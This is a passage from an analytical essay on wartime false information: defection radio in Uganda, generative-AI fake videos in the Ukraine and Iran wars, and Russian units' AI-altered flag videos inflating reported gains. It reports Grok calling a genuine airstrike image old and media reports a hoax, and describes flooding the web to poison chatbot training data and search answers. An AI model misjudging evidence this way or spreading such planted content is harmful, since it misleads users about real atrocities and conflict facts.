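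Falsehoods lasted longest where they were hard to check against events. Hussein could not go on believing in an Egyptian victory while Israeli planes bombed his army, but estimates of enemy manpower in Vietnam could stay wrong for years because the communists did not have to commit all their forces at once. Even contradictory evidence that arrived quickly did not always correct a false belief. Japanese commanders who knew that American carriers were still at sea explained them as survivors, much as the sides in the earlier calculations explained away their defeats.

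### Broadcasts that reduced the fighting

Accurate information can weaken an army's will to fight. The Lord's Resistance Army, which Joseph Kony formed in northern Uganda in the late 1980s, abducted children and made them soldiers. Uganda offered its fighters an amnesty in 2000, but many were afraid to go home. Local radio stations broadcast interviews with fighters who had surrendered, appeals from parents, and instructions for giving up safely. *Encouraging Rebel Demobilization by Radio in Uganda and the D.R. Congo* (2016) describes how foreign organisations later took these "come home" messages to the Democratic Republic of the Congo and the Central African Republic.

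In *The Reach of Radio*, Armand, Atwell and Gomes (2020) measured the effect of these broadcasts between 2008 and 2015. Stations might have opened where the war was already changing, so simply comparing places with and without coverage could mislead. The economists therefore divided the region into squares 14 kilometres across and calculated how much of each square each station could reach. Hills block FM signals, so nearby squares can receive very different amounts of messaging for reasons unrelated to the war. The economists also followed each square over time as 19 stations began to broadcast the messages. To check their method, they placed imaginary stations at random on the map and found that these had no effect.

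*Rebel radio* (2020), the American Economic Association's summary of the published results, reports that the broadcasts prevented about 1,151 deaths and accounted for 297 of the 2,073 people who returned from the group, or about one in seven. Twenty more minutes of messages a day reduced attacks on civilians and clashes with security forces by 1%. In an earlier version, Armand, Atwell and Gomes (2018) estimated that more than an hour a day reduced deaths by almost 15%. They estimated that the broadcasts prevented more than 2,200 deaths, about twice the published figure, so the total is uncertain, though both versions found that the broadcasts saved lives. The 2018 version also found that the rebels looted more as they lost members.

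The messages probably worked because fighters could judge whether they were true. A former comrade's voice on the radio was strong evidence that the army had not killed him when he surrendered. Voice cloning now weakens this evidence, because an army that killed a defector could still broadcast messages in his voice.

The broadcasts persuaded individual fighters to leave but did not change what Kony would accept in a settlement, and the study does not show that they ended the war. Kony never signed a final peace agreement, and his group shrank from as many as 3,000 members to about 200 partly because several armies were hunting it. Higher cotton prices made the broadcasts more effective and higher groundnut prices made them less so, which suggests that fighters also considered how they would make a living.

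Radio can also increase violence. Armand and colleagues cite David Yanagizawa-Drott's finding that propaganda broadcasts encouraged killings in the 1994 Rwandan genocide. *War of the Waves*, a study of the BBC's wartime broadcasts to Italy, found that they strengthened the resistance to the German occupation. Stronger resistance can mean more fighting in the short term, even if it brings liberation closer.

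### Why the effect on a war's length is hard to show

Few studies directly test whether press freedom, censorship or propaganda changes how long wars last, and simple comparisons would be unreliable. Countries with a free press are usually democracies, and they tend to be richer and to fight different opponents. Governments also tighten censorship when a war drags on or goes badly. Censorship could therefore be correlated with longer wars even if it had no effect on their length.

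There are also too few wars to detect a moderate effect. Suppose that half of the 92 wars in Eric Min's data involved heavy false reporting, and that all wars within each group had the same constant chance of ending each month. By the standard formula for comparing durations, researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting the effect only if false reports made the average war about 80% longer. To have the same chance of detecting a one-third increase, the rough estimate for Korea, they would need about 380 wars. In practice they would need more, because wars differ in many other ways.

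Case studies avoid some of these problems, but they require judging what leaders would have done without the falsehood. This is easiest when a leader changed course soon after learning the truth and had few other reasons to do so. Hussein comes closest, since he sought a ceasefire within about a day, but Israel was also destroying his army at the time. The military pressure that corrected his beliefs would have pushed him to stop anyway.

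## What generative AI has changed in wartime information

In the four cases from 1944 to 2020, false reports reached leaders as numbers, telegrams and telephone calls. Generative AI adds realistic video, images and voices, which almost anyone can now make in minutes, and fluent text in dozens of languages. Whether this could slow the end of a war depends on three things that people often confuse: whether someone sees a fake (exposure), whether they take it for true or change their mind about the war because of it (belief), and whether a person with power over the war makes a different decision as a result (action). Since 2025, researchers and companies have counted exposure many times. They have measured belief mostly in experiments unrelated to war, and they have hardly any evidence about action.

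### Counting fakes and views

As late as July 2024, AI-altered videos about the war in Ukraine had "yet to fool a broad audience", according to *AI tools usage for disinformation in the war in Ukraine* (2024) by DFRLab, a research lab at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank. Propagandists found it just as easy to put a false caption on real footage or to hire actors.

In autumn 2025, OpenAI's Sora 2 let users turn a written prompt into a short, detailed video. From November, as Russian troops besieged the Ukrainian city of Pokrovsk, AI-generated clips of Ukrainian soldiers weeping or surrendering spread on TikTok and YouTube. For GADMO's *Weeping soldiers, allegations of desertion* (2026), fact-checkers at the news agency AFP examined more than 70 accounts that shared such clips in German, French, Polish and Slovak. Some clips had millions of views. The clips often had visible flaws,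 such as a soldier who walked easily with his leg in plaster. Some still carried the Sora logo, though Russian-language tutorials explained how to remove it.

Generative AI mainly reduces the time and skill needed to make content. In *AI-generated Iran war videos surge*, Copeland quotes a media researcher who says work that once required professional video production now takes minutes. Someone who can make clips for almost nothing can keep posting them even if most get few views. One TikTok account, since deleted, posted dozens of clips of crying soldiers. According to the German broadcaster DW, most of them seem to have had only a few thousand views, but four had more than 800,000 and the most popular had over 2.1 million.

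The most widely quoted count of synthetic videos for Ukraine comes from Sensity AI, a deepfake detection company. Ukrainian officials say Sensity identified more than 1,000, according to Kyiv Post's *Russia Floods Info Space With AI War Videos as Gains Stall*. *Deepfakes of frontline Ukrainian soldiers aim to undermine morale* (Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien, 2026) reports more precisely that Sensity found more than 1,000 similar videos on social media and identified a core set of 60 as manipulated with AI. The larger figure therefore probably counts the videos that fit the pattern, and the smaller one those that Sensity confirmed as AI-made.

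View totals can mislead in a similar way. DFRLab's *AI-generated YouTube channels co-opt war coverage to farm nearly two billion views* (2026) describes 26 channels that used AI-written scripts, synthetic voices and, in some cases, synthetic newsreaders. They mixed real news with invented events, such as the destruction of the Ukrainian port of Mykolaiv. One channel accounted for over a billion of the more than 1.8 billion total views. Some channels also existed years before the AI operation began in 2025, so an unknown part of the total may have come from ordinary videos.

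The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and counts of fakes from the first two weeks of the war range from about a hundred to tens of thousands. The New York Times identified more than 110 different AI-made images and videos, according to The Decoder's *AI-generated war footage is going viral*. *The AI Propaganda War* (2026), by Cyabra, a company that tracks fake accounts, counts more than 37,000 pieces of AI-generated or manipulated content in the first week alone. The Times counted each fake once, while Cyabra included other kinds of manipulated content and probably counted many posts of the same item.

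Estimates of how often people viewed the fakes also vary. ABC 17 News reported tens of millions of views after nearly two weeks, Cyabra reported 145 million, and BBC Verify, the broadcaster's fact-checking team, reported hundreds of millions. Cyabra's figures average about 3,900 views per item. These totals don't show how many people saw the fakes, since one person can account for many views. A view may also last only a few seconds.

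The number of false claims grew more slowly than the views suggest. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, lists the distinct false claims about each war, counting each once however often people repeat it. *Israel-Iran War* (Sadeghi, Howard and Lin, 2025) listed 26 about the 12-day war between Israel and Iran by 26 June 2025, 13 days after it began, or two a day. NewsGuard's list for the 2026 war grew at the same rate at first, reaching 50 claims in 25 days. Growth then slowed to about one claim every two days, and *2026 Iran War False Claims Tracking Center* (Marchl, Rubinson and colleagues, 2026) listed 169 by 13 November. The early rates may be similar only because NewsGuard's staff can check a limited number of claims. They may also be similar because AI has changed how people illustrate false claims more than how many different ones they invent.

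### How much of the false content was AI-made

In most earlier wars, people who wanted to mislead others online used real footage from another time or place. This was still the main method in June 2025. According to The Jerusalem Post, the Israeli Internet Association studied 592 fact-checks of claims about that month's war, which 50 organisations had published in 17 languages. More than 70% of the false content was real material taken out of context, such as a 2015 Chinese firefighting drill presented as an Iranian attack on oil refineries in Haifa. AI tools produced about a fifth.

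The AI share has grown since then. *Israel-Iran War* (2025) and *Disinformation About the US–Israel War on Iran* (2026) give monthly figures from the European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO), an EU-funded network of fact-checkers. The Quint's *How AI Is Reshaping the Future of Warfare* gives a figure for the claims one Indian team checked in the first 26 days of the 2026 war. The team saw fewer old clips than in the wars in Ukraine and Gaza.

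| Month | Fact-checks counted | Share involving AI | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 1,502 on all topics | 10% | EDMO |
| June 2025 | 592 on the war between Israel and Iran | About 20% | The Jerusalem Post |
| December 2025 | 1,605 on all topics | 16% | GADMO |
| March 2026 | 1,690 on all topics | 20% | EDMO |
| March 2026 | One team's checks on the Iran war | Nearly 50% | The Quint |

EDMO does not report AI's share of false content about the Iran war, but it can be roughly estimated from EDMO's figures. In March 2026 its members published 665 fact-checks about the war and 338 about AI-made content on any subject. If all 338 had concerned the war, 51% of the war fact-checks would have involved AI. If AI's share on other subjects had stayed at February's overall level of 17%, the war's share would have been about 25%. The true share in Europe was therefore probably between a quarter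 and a half.

AFP's *'Narrative war'* (2026) describes other false content that still circulated in 2026, including old photographs and video game footage passed off as missile strikes. EDMO traced one clip, said to show an Israeli F-35 fighter going down in June 2025, to the game Arma 3. None of these counts gives a separate share for game footage.

All of these percentages describe false items that fact-checkers chose to examine. Fact-checkers may choose AI-made items more often because AI is in the news, or they may miss the best fakes. The earlier calculations on learning depend instead on the share of all war reports that are unreliable. Even if half the false clips in a feed are AI-made, most of its clips could still be true.

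False claims are harder to disprove when they use AI-made footage instead of old footage. In March 2026 a video and a photograph circulated as proof that Iranian missiles had hit the American aircraft carrier Abraham Lincoln. Marchl and colleagues showed that the video had been online since June 2025 and the photograph since 2013. An AI-made clip has no earlier original to find, so fact-checkers have to rely on visible mistakes or detection software. The Quint's team found that some of its tools failed on fake footage of missile strikes and bombings. Google's SynthID can recognise only images and videos made with Google's own programs.

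### Different messages for different audiences

Sensity AI's *Targeted Cognitive Effects Across the Narrative Kill Chain* sorts the fake videos about Ukraine by their apparent audience. Videos for Ukrainian soldiers show units surrounded and officers insulting recruits, and present surrender as a reasonable way out. Videos for Ukrainian civilians, often in Ukrainian or a local dialect, blame the government and the army for people's suffering. Videos for Western audiences show exhausted soldiers or under-age recruits, implying that aid is pointless. Sensity's founder told Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien that no single clip needs to go viral when thousands of them each target a small audience.

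Sensity inferred these purposes from the content of the videos and did not measure whether the videos achieved them. Propagandists have long told different audiences different things, but they used to need writers and actors for each one. AI models can now produce such content in dozens of languages at little extra cost, according to *InfoOps Bench* (2026), which tests how far people can use these models to create posts that spread the claims of authoritarian governments.

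Many of these messages would shorten a war if their targets believed them. A Ukrainian government that lost confidence in its army would lower its estimate of its chances, bringing it closer to Russia's estimate, and the two sides could settle sooner, on terms that suited Russia. *Russia spreading fake TikTok videos*, from the Ukrainian state news agency Ukrinform, makes a similar point, describing AI-made street interviews in which "ordinary Ukrainians" call for peace at any cost. In the Iran war, 47 fake accounts posted videos of flag-draped coffins and grieving American families that drew more than 40 million views, according to Cyabra's *How Iran Uses AI-Generated Content* (2026). Any Americans who believed these videos would have had a reason to want the war to stop.

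Fakes are more likely to prolong a war if they make one side overconfident. The Israeli Internet Association found that 90% of the AI-made content from June 2025 served Iran, and most of the false content about that month's war exaggerated military power. *A War of Narratives Powered by AI*, published in 2026 by the Iranian fact-checkers at Factnameh, describes AI-made videos of a huge missile barrage on Israel and of Jerusalem in ruins, when the real strikes had damaged several buildings. An Iranian who believed the videos would have overestimated what the next barrage could achieve.

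The same video can also lower one side's confidence and raise the other's. GADMO cites an analysis of Telegram channels that pose as Ukrainian and publish gloomy forecasts about the war. These channels have hardly any links to real Ukrainian channels but many to Russian ones, so they mostly give Russians a distorted picture of Ukraine. If Ukrainians dismiss a video of weeping soldiers but Russians believe it, Russians become more optimistic and the gap between the two sides' expectations widens.

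Some of the people who make these fakes have no war aims. Marchl and colleagues found that most of the false claims about the 2026 war favoured Iran, but only a handful began with Iranian state media. Tuquero (2026) describes a synthetic American soldier, soaked and freezing, who asks viewers whether she has earned their "follow". Platforms pay some users according to how many people see their posts, which gives those users a reason to publish whatever attracts attention. This incentive probably favours dramatic victories and disasters over the indecisive fighting that fills most of a long war.

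### Can people tell real video from synthetic?

For *Sure Enough to Share?* (2026), Xue, Qian and colleagues showed 973 American adults 18 short clips each in November 2025. Half were real and half were generated by Sora 2, Google's Veo 3 or Midjourney. Participants knew that some clips were synthetic, and they correctly identified clips as real or synthetic 62.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

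In *Synthetic Realities*, Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025) report an experiment in which 87 people judged whether video clips were real or AI-generated. Participants were right about 60% of all clips and 64% of the real ones. They recognised 79% of the AI-generated clips made by animating a still image, but only 43% of those that Veo 3 made from a written prompt. They could replay each clip as often as they liked.

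A viewer's judgement that a clip is real is weak evidence that it is. Suppose viewers are right 62.5% of the time about both real and synthetic clips. A verdict of "real" then has a likelihood ratio of 0.625/0.375, or about 1.7, so someone who had thought the clip equally likely to be real or fake would now put the chance that it is real at 62.5%. In the smaller experiment, viewers accepted 64% of the real clips and 57% of the Veo 3 ones, so the ratio is 0.64/0.57, or about 1.1, and the chance would rise only to 53%. Looking at such a clip gives viewers almost no evidence of whether it is real, so they have to judge it by who posted it and whether other evidence agrees.

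The second result rests on only six Veo 3 clips, and the designers who made them submitted their best attempts. Neither experiment used current war footage. Xue and colleagues chose everyday health, environmental and entertainment scenes, while the other experiment's clips showed nature, films and history. Footage from a front line is often dark, shaky and distant, which could hide a generator's mistakes. But both experiments removed the sound, and someone who knows the war might recognize a fake from a wrong accent or an impossible weapon.

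Participants in these experiments were also looking for fakes, which people seldom do on their phones. The fact-checker Alexios Mantzarlis told the Reuters Institute that people scroll past and keep a quick impression, even of items they would recognise as fake if they stopped to look. The experiments may therefore overestimate how well people spot fakes in practice. They also showed viewers equal numbers of real and synthetic clips, and a person who sees few fakes will be right more often simply by assuming everything is real.

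Xue and colleagues found that participants were about as accurate as they expected to be, though they overrated themselves relative to others. Those who were too certain about individual clips were more willing to share them and more inclined to call them real. Most participants had little interest in sharing the clips, and average willingness was 2.4 on a scale from 1 to 7.

Professional journalists also mistake fakes for real images. In June 2025, news organisations including The New York Times at first treated a manipulated video of Evin prison in Tehran as real, according to Myers, Odenheimer and Solomon. In 2026, Der Spiegel, Die Zeit and Süddeutsche Zeitung published AI-made images that had come through an Iranian agency network, The Decoder reports. These mistakes are more serious than a fake clip going viral, because ministers and their staff read newspapers. But investigators who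 have time can usually do better. Sam Dubberley of Human Rights Watch told the Reuters Institute that fakes slow down his team's work on possible war crimes but don't fundamentally change it.

Content can also change minds without misleading anyone about its origin. *InfoOps Bench* cites experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) as evidence that AI-generated content can shift attitudes at scale. Even a small shift would matter if it affected the right people. In the earlier example, A and B could barely settle after two net wins for A, because the gap between their estimates was 0.18 and the limit was 0.2. Raising A's estimate of its own chances by three percentage points would have removed the bargaining range.

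Results on political attitudes probably do not apply to such estimates. A general who becomes too hopeful about an offensive will see how far it gets, whereas opinions about taxes or immigration are not tested in battle. Experiments also usually give people one message at a time, while a government at war receives conflicting reports from officers, allies and spies. Persuasion is more likely to matter for questions that fighting resolves slowly, such as how long the enemy's public will tolerate the war.

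### Asking a chatbot whether footage is real

Many people now ask chatbots whether wartime news is real. In June 2025 a fake newscast about a bombed airport received almost 7 million views on X. Hundreds of users asked Grok, the platform's chatbot, whether it was real, according to Michigan Public's *As Iran and Israel fought, people turned to AI for facts* (2025). They were few compared with the views, but Grok replies in public, so other users see its answers too.

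Grok has misidentified real war images and told users that AI-generated footage was real. On the first day of the 2026 war, an airstrike on a school in the Iranian town of Minab killed at least 168 people, many of them children. When users asked about a genuine image of the destruction, Grok replied that it was old. The European Broadcasting Union's *AI on the frontlines* reports that Grok repeated this for hours and called media reports a hoax, while accepting messages from accounts that offered no evidence. EDMO found that Grok also mistook pictures of a 2024 missile strike in Lebanon for a festival in Spain. Myth Detector's *How Sora-Generated Videos Are Used to Discredit Ukrainian Soldiers* reports that Grok told users in several languages that the Sora clips of crying soldiers were not AI-generated.

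These are single cases, so they do not show how often Grok is wrong. NewsGuard's *AI False Claims Monitor* reports that 11 leading chatbots repeated false claims about 28% of the time in June 2025. The test covered all the month's news, including the wars in Iran and Ukraine and a shooting in Minnesota. Repeating a false claim is a different mistake from misjudging a video, and newer models may do better or worse.

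A chatbot's errors are more harmful than the same number of errors by separate people. If a hundred viewers judge a clip independently and each is right 62.5% of the time, the majority will almost always be right. If all of them ask Grok, they all get the same answer, right or wrong. Anyone who sees a hundred people repeating it may mistake the repetition for strong confirmation. Japanese headquarters made the same mistake in 1944, when it treated the Combined Fleet's copy of a report as a second source.

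Propagandists can also try to influence chatbots' answers by publishing large amounts of text online. Developers train language models on pages collected from the web, and many chatbots also search the web before answering. A false story on hundreds of sites might therefore enter a model's training data or appear in a chatbot's search results, even if hardly any people visit the sites. Search is the faster route, because a new page can affect an answer as soon as the search engine lists it. Minor incidents at the front are easy targets, since few reliable outlets will have written about them.

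The Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites, publishes on this scale. Before Bulgaria's election in April 2026, it was putting out 6,000 articles a month in Bulgarian, about 200 a day, according to EDMO. Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien report that it also picks up the synthetic videos of Ukrainian soldiers once they have spread on social media.

Measuring the effect on chatbots is harder than counting articles. GADMO describes a test that the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation in London, published in October 2025. Almost a fifth of the chatbots' responses cited sources that the institute attributed to the Russian state. This shows that Russian state sources reach people who ask an apparently neutral assistant about the war. It does not show that mass publishing caused the citations, or that a fifth of the answers were false, since a chatbot may cite a Russian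 ministry only to report what Russia claims.

A government can influence a model more directly if it controls the developer. *How AI-Driven Influence Operations Attack Ukraine* (Vlahčević Lisinski, 2026) cites an analysis which found that content controls in Chinese models lead them to reproduce the Kremlin's account of the war. This might matter for diplomacy if officials in mediating countries relied on such models for background, but nobody has shown that they do.

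### Evidence of changed decisions

The clearest responses to wartime fakes came from internet companies. TikTok deleted accounts that seemed to be behind the videos of crying soldiers. X announced on 4 March 2026 that it would suspend creators from its revenue-sharing scheme for 90 days if they failed to disclose AI-generated content about armed conflicts. The counts and experiments above include no case of a government changing its military plans or its terms for peace because of a synthetic video.

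Such a case would be hard to find even if it existed, because governments keep their assessments secret during a war. The false reports about Formosa and Jordan became clear only after officers and kings gave their accounts or historians read the files. One can still look for visible policy changes consistent with a successful campaign. Russia's campaign against European support for Ukraine is a useful test because the amounts of aid are public.

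Storm-1516, a Russian influence network, published 34 false claims about France and Germany between January 2025 and early 2026 that received 274 million views, according to NewsGuard figures that Vlahčević Lisinski cites. The claims portrayed Ukraine as a burden that was bankrupting Europe and dragging it towards war. In the same period, Germany became Ukraine's largest military donor, with €9 billion. Without the campaign, German aid might have been higher. The network also probably chose Germany because its aid was growing, so aid and propaganda would have risen together whatever effect the propaganda had.

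The 99% fall in American aid in 2025 is no better evidence that propaganda works. A new administration had taken office in Washington, and according to Vlahčević Lisinski, Storm-1516 turned to France and Germany after the Americans had stopped paying.

Some senior officials spread false claims during the Iran war without AI. In a text-only post on X, Ali Larijani, secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, put American deaths at more than 500, when the US military had confirmed six. Factnameh found no evidence for Larijani's figure. If he believed it, he had overestimated American losses about eightyfold, and those losses bear directly on how soon the United States might give up. He may equally have known the figure was false and published it to encourage Iranians.

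Synthetic video could mislead commanders directly, without first swaying public opinion. Researchers at the Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank, suggest in *Russia is integrating AI models into its cognitive warfare campaign against Ukraine* that some Russian units may publish AI-altered footage, such as videos of soldiers raising flags in villages, to convince their own military leadership that they have met their deadlines.

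## Fabricated victories and what leaders believe: Russia in 2026

ISW suspects that some Russian units use AI-altered videos to persuade their own superiors. If they do, synthetic video has entered the reports leaders receive from their own side, the same kind of source that misled leaders in 1944 and 1967. Russia in 2026 is the best-documented case. Its military announced the capture of towns that Ukraine still held, and its negotiators made similar claims at peace talks. Whether this prolonged the war depends largely on what Vladimir Putin believes, and there is much less evidence about that.

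### How a president learns about the front

A president at war depends mostly on his own army's reports. NV's *Russian military generates AI deepfakes to claim territorial gains in Ukraine* (2026), a Ukrainian news site's summary of a Financial Times investigation, quotes an anonymous source on how such reports reach Putin. An officer who claims to have taken a settlement brags about it to his colonel, and the boast passes up through a general, a lieutenant general and the General Staff to Putin. By then, the source said, the troops are already retreating.

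Putin can also learn about the war from intelligence agencies, the news and foreign officials. The table shows how a false video of a captured town could reach a leader through each channel, and what might expose it.

| Channel | How a false video could get in | What could expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Army reports | A unit commander submits it as proof | Drone flights, inspectors, neighbouring units |
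| Intelligence agencies | Analysts copy the claim from army reports | Satellite images, intercepted enemy messages |
| News and social media | Bloggers or the defence ministry post it | Bloggers with contacts at the front, foreign maps |
| Foreign officials | They repeat what they saw in the news | Their own governments' intelligence |

The same video can reach a leader through several channels. A unit might submit it, the defence ministry might post it, and an intelligence summary might quote the ministry. The leader could then count one report three times, as Japanese headquarters counted one report twice in 1944.

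### Flags over places Russia did not hold

Between June and August 2026, the Institute for the Study of War (ISW) found at least 35 videos, apparently altered with AI, that Russian sources used to claim the capture of Ukrainian towns and villages. Most showed soldiers with Russian flags. Detection software flagged 10 of the videos as altered, with high confidence. ISW saw the first on 11 June and counted at least 8 that month, 13 in July and 14 in August. Ukraine still held most of these places at the end of August.

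The makers probably began with real footage of each place and used a video generator, such as OpenAI's Sora or ByteDance's Seedance, to add a soldier and a flag. Analysts usually check wartime footage by matching its buildings and roads to satellite images. In these videos the buildings and roads match because the village is real, so analysts have to look closely at the soldier and the flag. In a clip set near the village of Bilyi Kolodyaz, the soldier was far too tall and then vanished. In another, the flag melted into a roof. The makers often zoomed, panned or cut to keep the added figures on screen only briefly.

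ISW calls the altered footage a "grassroots effort" by several pro-war bloggers and some units, and it had seen at least ten regiments and brigades featured in the videos. It also says that Russian sources use the footage in a deliberate campaign to make a Russian victory look inevitable. These descriptions seem to conflict, but both could be true if units make the videos for their own reasons and officials then find them useful.

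On 3 July Putin held a staged meeting with commanders and greatly exaggerated Russian gains in the town of Kostyantynivka. On 3 and 4 July, Russian sources posted at least four suspected or confirmed AI-altered videos of soldiers with flags in the town. Someone may have ordered the videos to support the president, or bloggers may simply have illustrated the day's news.

The 36th Motor Rifle Brigade had a more obvious motive. A blogger credited it with taking seven settlements more than 10 kilometres beyond the Russian front line, and mentioned it in several suspected fakes. On 4 March, three months before ISW saw its first AI-altered flag video, a Ukrainian military observer reported that the brigade's superiors had investigated it and found it was exaggerating its gains.

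The Bilyi Kolodyaz case suggests that some senior officers knew about the fakes. The video appeared on 27 July. Three days later, according to a Russian source that follows that part of the army, the general in charge dismissed the commanders of the regiment and one of its battalions. About a week after the video appeared, the defence ministry announced the capture of the village anyway, while Ukraine's General Staff said the Russians were still 10 kilometres away. If the dismissals happened, at least one general knew the footage was false. The ministry may have believed other reports from the area, or it may not have cared whether its claim was true.

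NV's *Russian regiment commander reportedly fired for using AI to fake battlefield gains* (2026) summarises a 5 December assessment in which ISW reports that the Russian command dismissed a regiment commander for presenting AI-manipulated videos as evidence of advances. This supports the idea that officers submit fakes to their superiors as well as posting them publicly. It also means that superiors sometimes catch the fakes, although generals may be punishing officers more for the public embarrassment than for the false report.

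### Dobropillya

On 16 October, Russia's chief of the General Staff, Valery Gerasimov, told Putin that Russian forces had taken Dobropillya, a town in the Donetsk region that is important for Ukrainian supplies, according to the Ukrainian news agency UNN. The defence ministry released a video of a soldier waving a Russian flag from the window of a ruined building. Ruslan Leviev, head of the Conflict Intelligence Team, which investigates the war using public evidence, told the Financial Times that the edge of the flag attached to the pole suddenly seemed to switch. He ruled out a camera or compression fault and called the fragment a fabrication. Nearly three weeks after Putin announced the town's fall, Ukrainian troops were still defending it.

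Gerasimov was exaggerating a real success. *The outcome of the battle for Donbas — and the war itself* (2026), from the independent Russian news outlet Meduza, reports that Russian troops had broken through between Dobropillya and the city of Kramatorsk, cut the road between them and begun storming Dobropillya. It describes the Ukrainian position there as a full-blown crisis. Europa Liberă's *Ce se întâmplă, de fapt, la Dobropilia* adds that Russian soldiers kept getting into the town but could not establish themselves. A commander could reasonably have expected to take it within days, so he may have seen an early report of its capture as a small lie that would soon be true.

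Pro-war Russian commentators mocked the announcement as war "on credit", according to *Tai – tikra gėda!* (2026), from the Lithuanian news site 15min. An army that is advancing quickly can easily make a premature claim true, but this advance slowed. At the end of November, Jomini of the West (2026), in *The Ground War Slowed. It Did Not Turn*, put the nearest Russian-held ground 1.4 kilometres from the road north out of Dobropillya, and recorded a sixth consecutive week in which Russia lost more territory than it gained.

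This makes the flag video's role unclear. Gerasimov may have seen it before he spoke to Putin, or the ministry may have looked for footage to support what he had already said. The video could have misled Putin only in the first case, and even then the fighting in the town would have made Gerasimov's report plausible without it.

### How reports grow on the way up

Russian commentators call such reports *krasivye doklady*, or "pretty reports". NV's *Kremlin uses fabricated battlefield reports to push maximalist demands in Ukraine talks* (2026) summarises ISW's account of a complaint by a prominent pro-war blogger on 14 November. According to the blogger, units send out a small assault or reconnaissance party and report capturing the whole settlement. He said commanders at each level inflate the reports further because successes earn promotions. He also complained that officials announce the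 capture of the same places several times and leave out Ukrainian counterattacks.

The totals that Russia's leaders claim are consistent with this. In September Putin said that Russia had taken 6,500 square kilometres since the start of the year. According to UNN, the Financial Times cited analysts who put the gain at no more than 1,500, while ISW's figure for January to October, after subtracting land that Ukraine retook, was 119.

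Adding about a third at each level would be enough to turn 1,500, the higher outside estimate, into Putin's figure of 6,500. According to the source, a claim changes hands five times between the officer who makes it and Putin, and five increases of about a third multiply a figure by 4.3. Each officer could think of himself as rounding up. Leaving out counterattacks adds a separate error, because an army that takes ten villages and loses nine has gained one but reports ten captures.

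Putin probably can't correct for the exaggeration by scaling the totals down, because it varies between units. A failing unit has more reason to invent victories than one that has taken a village, so the exaggeration would be greatest where the army is doing worst. Putin would then lack the evidence he most needs to judge his chances.

Rob Lee, an analyst at the Foreign Policy Research Institute, an American think tank, says in *Does Putin Have Any Clue About the Real Ukrainian Frontline?* (Kirichenko, 2026) that Putin sets impossible objectives and deadlines, and that commanders lie to avoid losing their jobs. He says their maps put Russian forces 10 to 15 kilometres further forward than they really are.

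The false reports also seem to affect military decisions. The Financial Times's source said the next orders assume Russian troops hold places they have already left, and that this causes enormous losses. Kirichenko describes commanders sending more men to capture ground they have already reported as taken. Lee says Ukraine has inflicted heavy losses on soldiers sent forward to raise flags. These accounts are the closest thing to evidence that wartime fakes have changed what an army does, but they mainly concern false reports, most of which would probably exist without AI.

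### The maps in Abu Dhabi

Russia, Ukraine and the United States met in Abu Dhabi on 10 and 11 November 2026, in their first three-way talks since February. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, citing his delegation, said the Russians had insisted they already held half of the Ukrainian-controlled part of the Donbas, the eastern area made up of the Donetsk and Luhansk regions. According to Meduza's *Zelensky says Russian delegation claimed to control parts of Donbas* (2026), he said Russian military and intelligence officers had told his team this "in all seriousness". The Ukrainians replied that they had videos and photographs showing that they held the land. Zelensky said American officials had confirmed Ukraine's version.

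In *The Worse Russia Does, the More It Wants* (2026), the political scientist Seva Gunitsky similarly writes that the Russians began by producing maps that showed them in control of heavily fortified Ukrainian towns, and that the American team rejected the maps as fiction.

Most of what the public knows about this exchange comes from Zelensky, who had an interest in making the Russians look absurd to Washington. Kirichenko notes that independent analysts who track the front support Ukraine's account of who holds the land. Their maps show that the Russian claim was false, but not whether the people who made it believed it.

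The maps are vivid but weak evidence of what Putin believes. An observer might start out thinking it equally likely that he believes the inflated picture and that he knows it is false. A misled president would probably send negotiators with these maps, say nine times in ten. A president who knew the truth might also send them to get better terms, say six times in ten. The likelihood ratio is then 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, so the maps raise the chance that Putin is misled only from 50% to 60%.

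The officers may also have had little choice but to reject the Ukrainian photographs. Meduza's *Who represented Russia at the Abu Dhabi peace talks?* (2026) describes a delegation that included military officials and officers of the FSB, Russia's security service. Gerasimov had told Putin that Dobropillya was under Russian control, so an officer who accepted the photographs would have been accusing his own chief of lying to the president.

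False reports could therefore obstruct a settlement even if every negotiator knew the truth. Two sides that want to stop fighting along the current front line have to agree on where it is. If Russia has announced the capture of a town that Ukraine still holds, accepting the real line would look like giving the town back. Russia would have to either ask for the town in negotiations or admit that its president had been wrong.

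The two sides had other reasons to disagree. They agreed on a prisoner exchange, and the head of the Russian delegation, Vladimir Medinsky, said the talks had mainly been about European security. According to Meduza's *Russia–Ukraine peace talks conclude in Abu Dhabi with prisoner exchange agreement* (2026), territory was still the largest obstacle, and American negotiators saw no trust between the sides. Even if the two sides had agreed on the map, they would still have had to settle whether Ukraine should hand over the land it held, as Russia was demanding.

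### Is Putin misled?

Lee thinks Putin probably believes the front is in better shape than it is. ISW judged in November that the senior command probably has a badly distorted picture of the front. If they are right, the false reports would affect both sides of the bargaining formula, because Putin would overestimate his chance of winning and underestimate the losses needed to win. Zelensky said Putin would tell the Americans he needed only another month or two to take the rest of eastern Ukraine. By Ukraine's count, Russia had about 54,400 men killed or wounded in October and 68,100 in November. Two more months at that rate would mean roughly 120,000 casualties, and a year would mean more than 700,000. A leader who expects 120,000 casualties will demand better terms than one who expects 700,000.

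But Putin has had chances to learn the truth. The pro-war bloggers who complain about pretty reports write publicly in Russian, so his staff could read them. In September he said that his troops had taken the small city of Sviatohirsk, and within days Ukraine released footage showing that it still held the city. The American envoys Steve Witkoff and Jared Kushner met him in Moscow on 12 November, the day after the Abu Dhabi talks. If American officials had confirmed Ukraine's map, as Zelensky said, the envoys could have told Putin, but no public account shows that they did.

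In late November Putin accepted that Ukraine still held part of the Donetsk region. Niland (2026), in *You Can't Solve Russia's War With Fantasy Facts*, puts that part at 10% and says Putin wondered aloud why Ukraine would not give up land it was bound to lose. Niland, who argues strongly for Ukraine's side, predicts that Russia will never take the rest of the Donbas by force. This suggests that the two sides disagreed about where the war was heading as well as where the front was.

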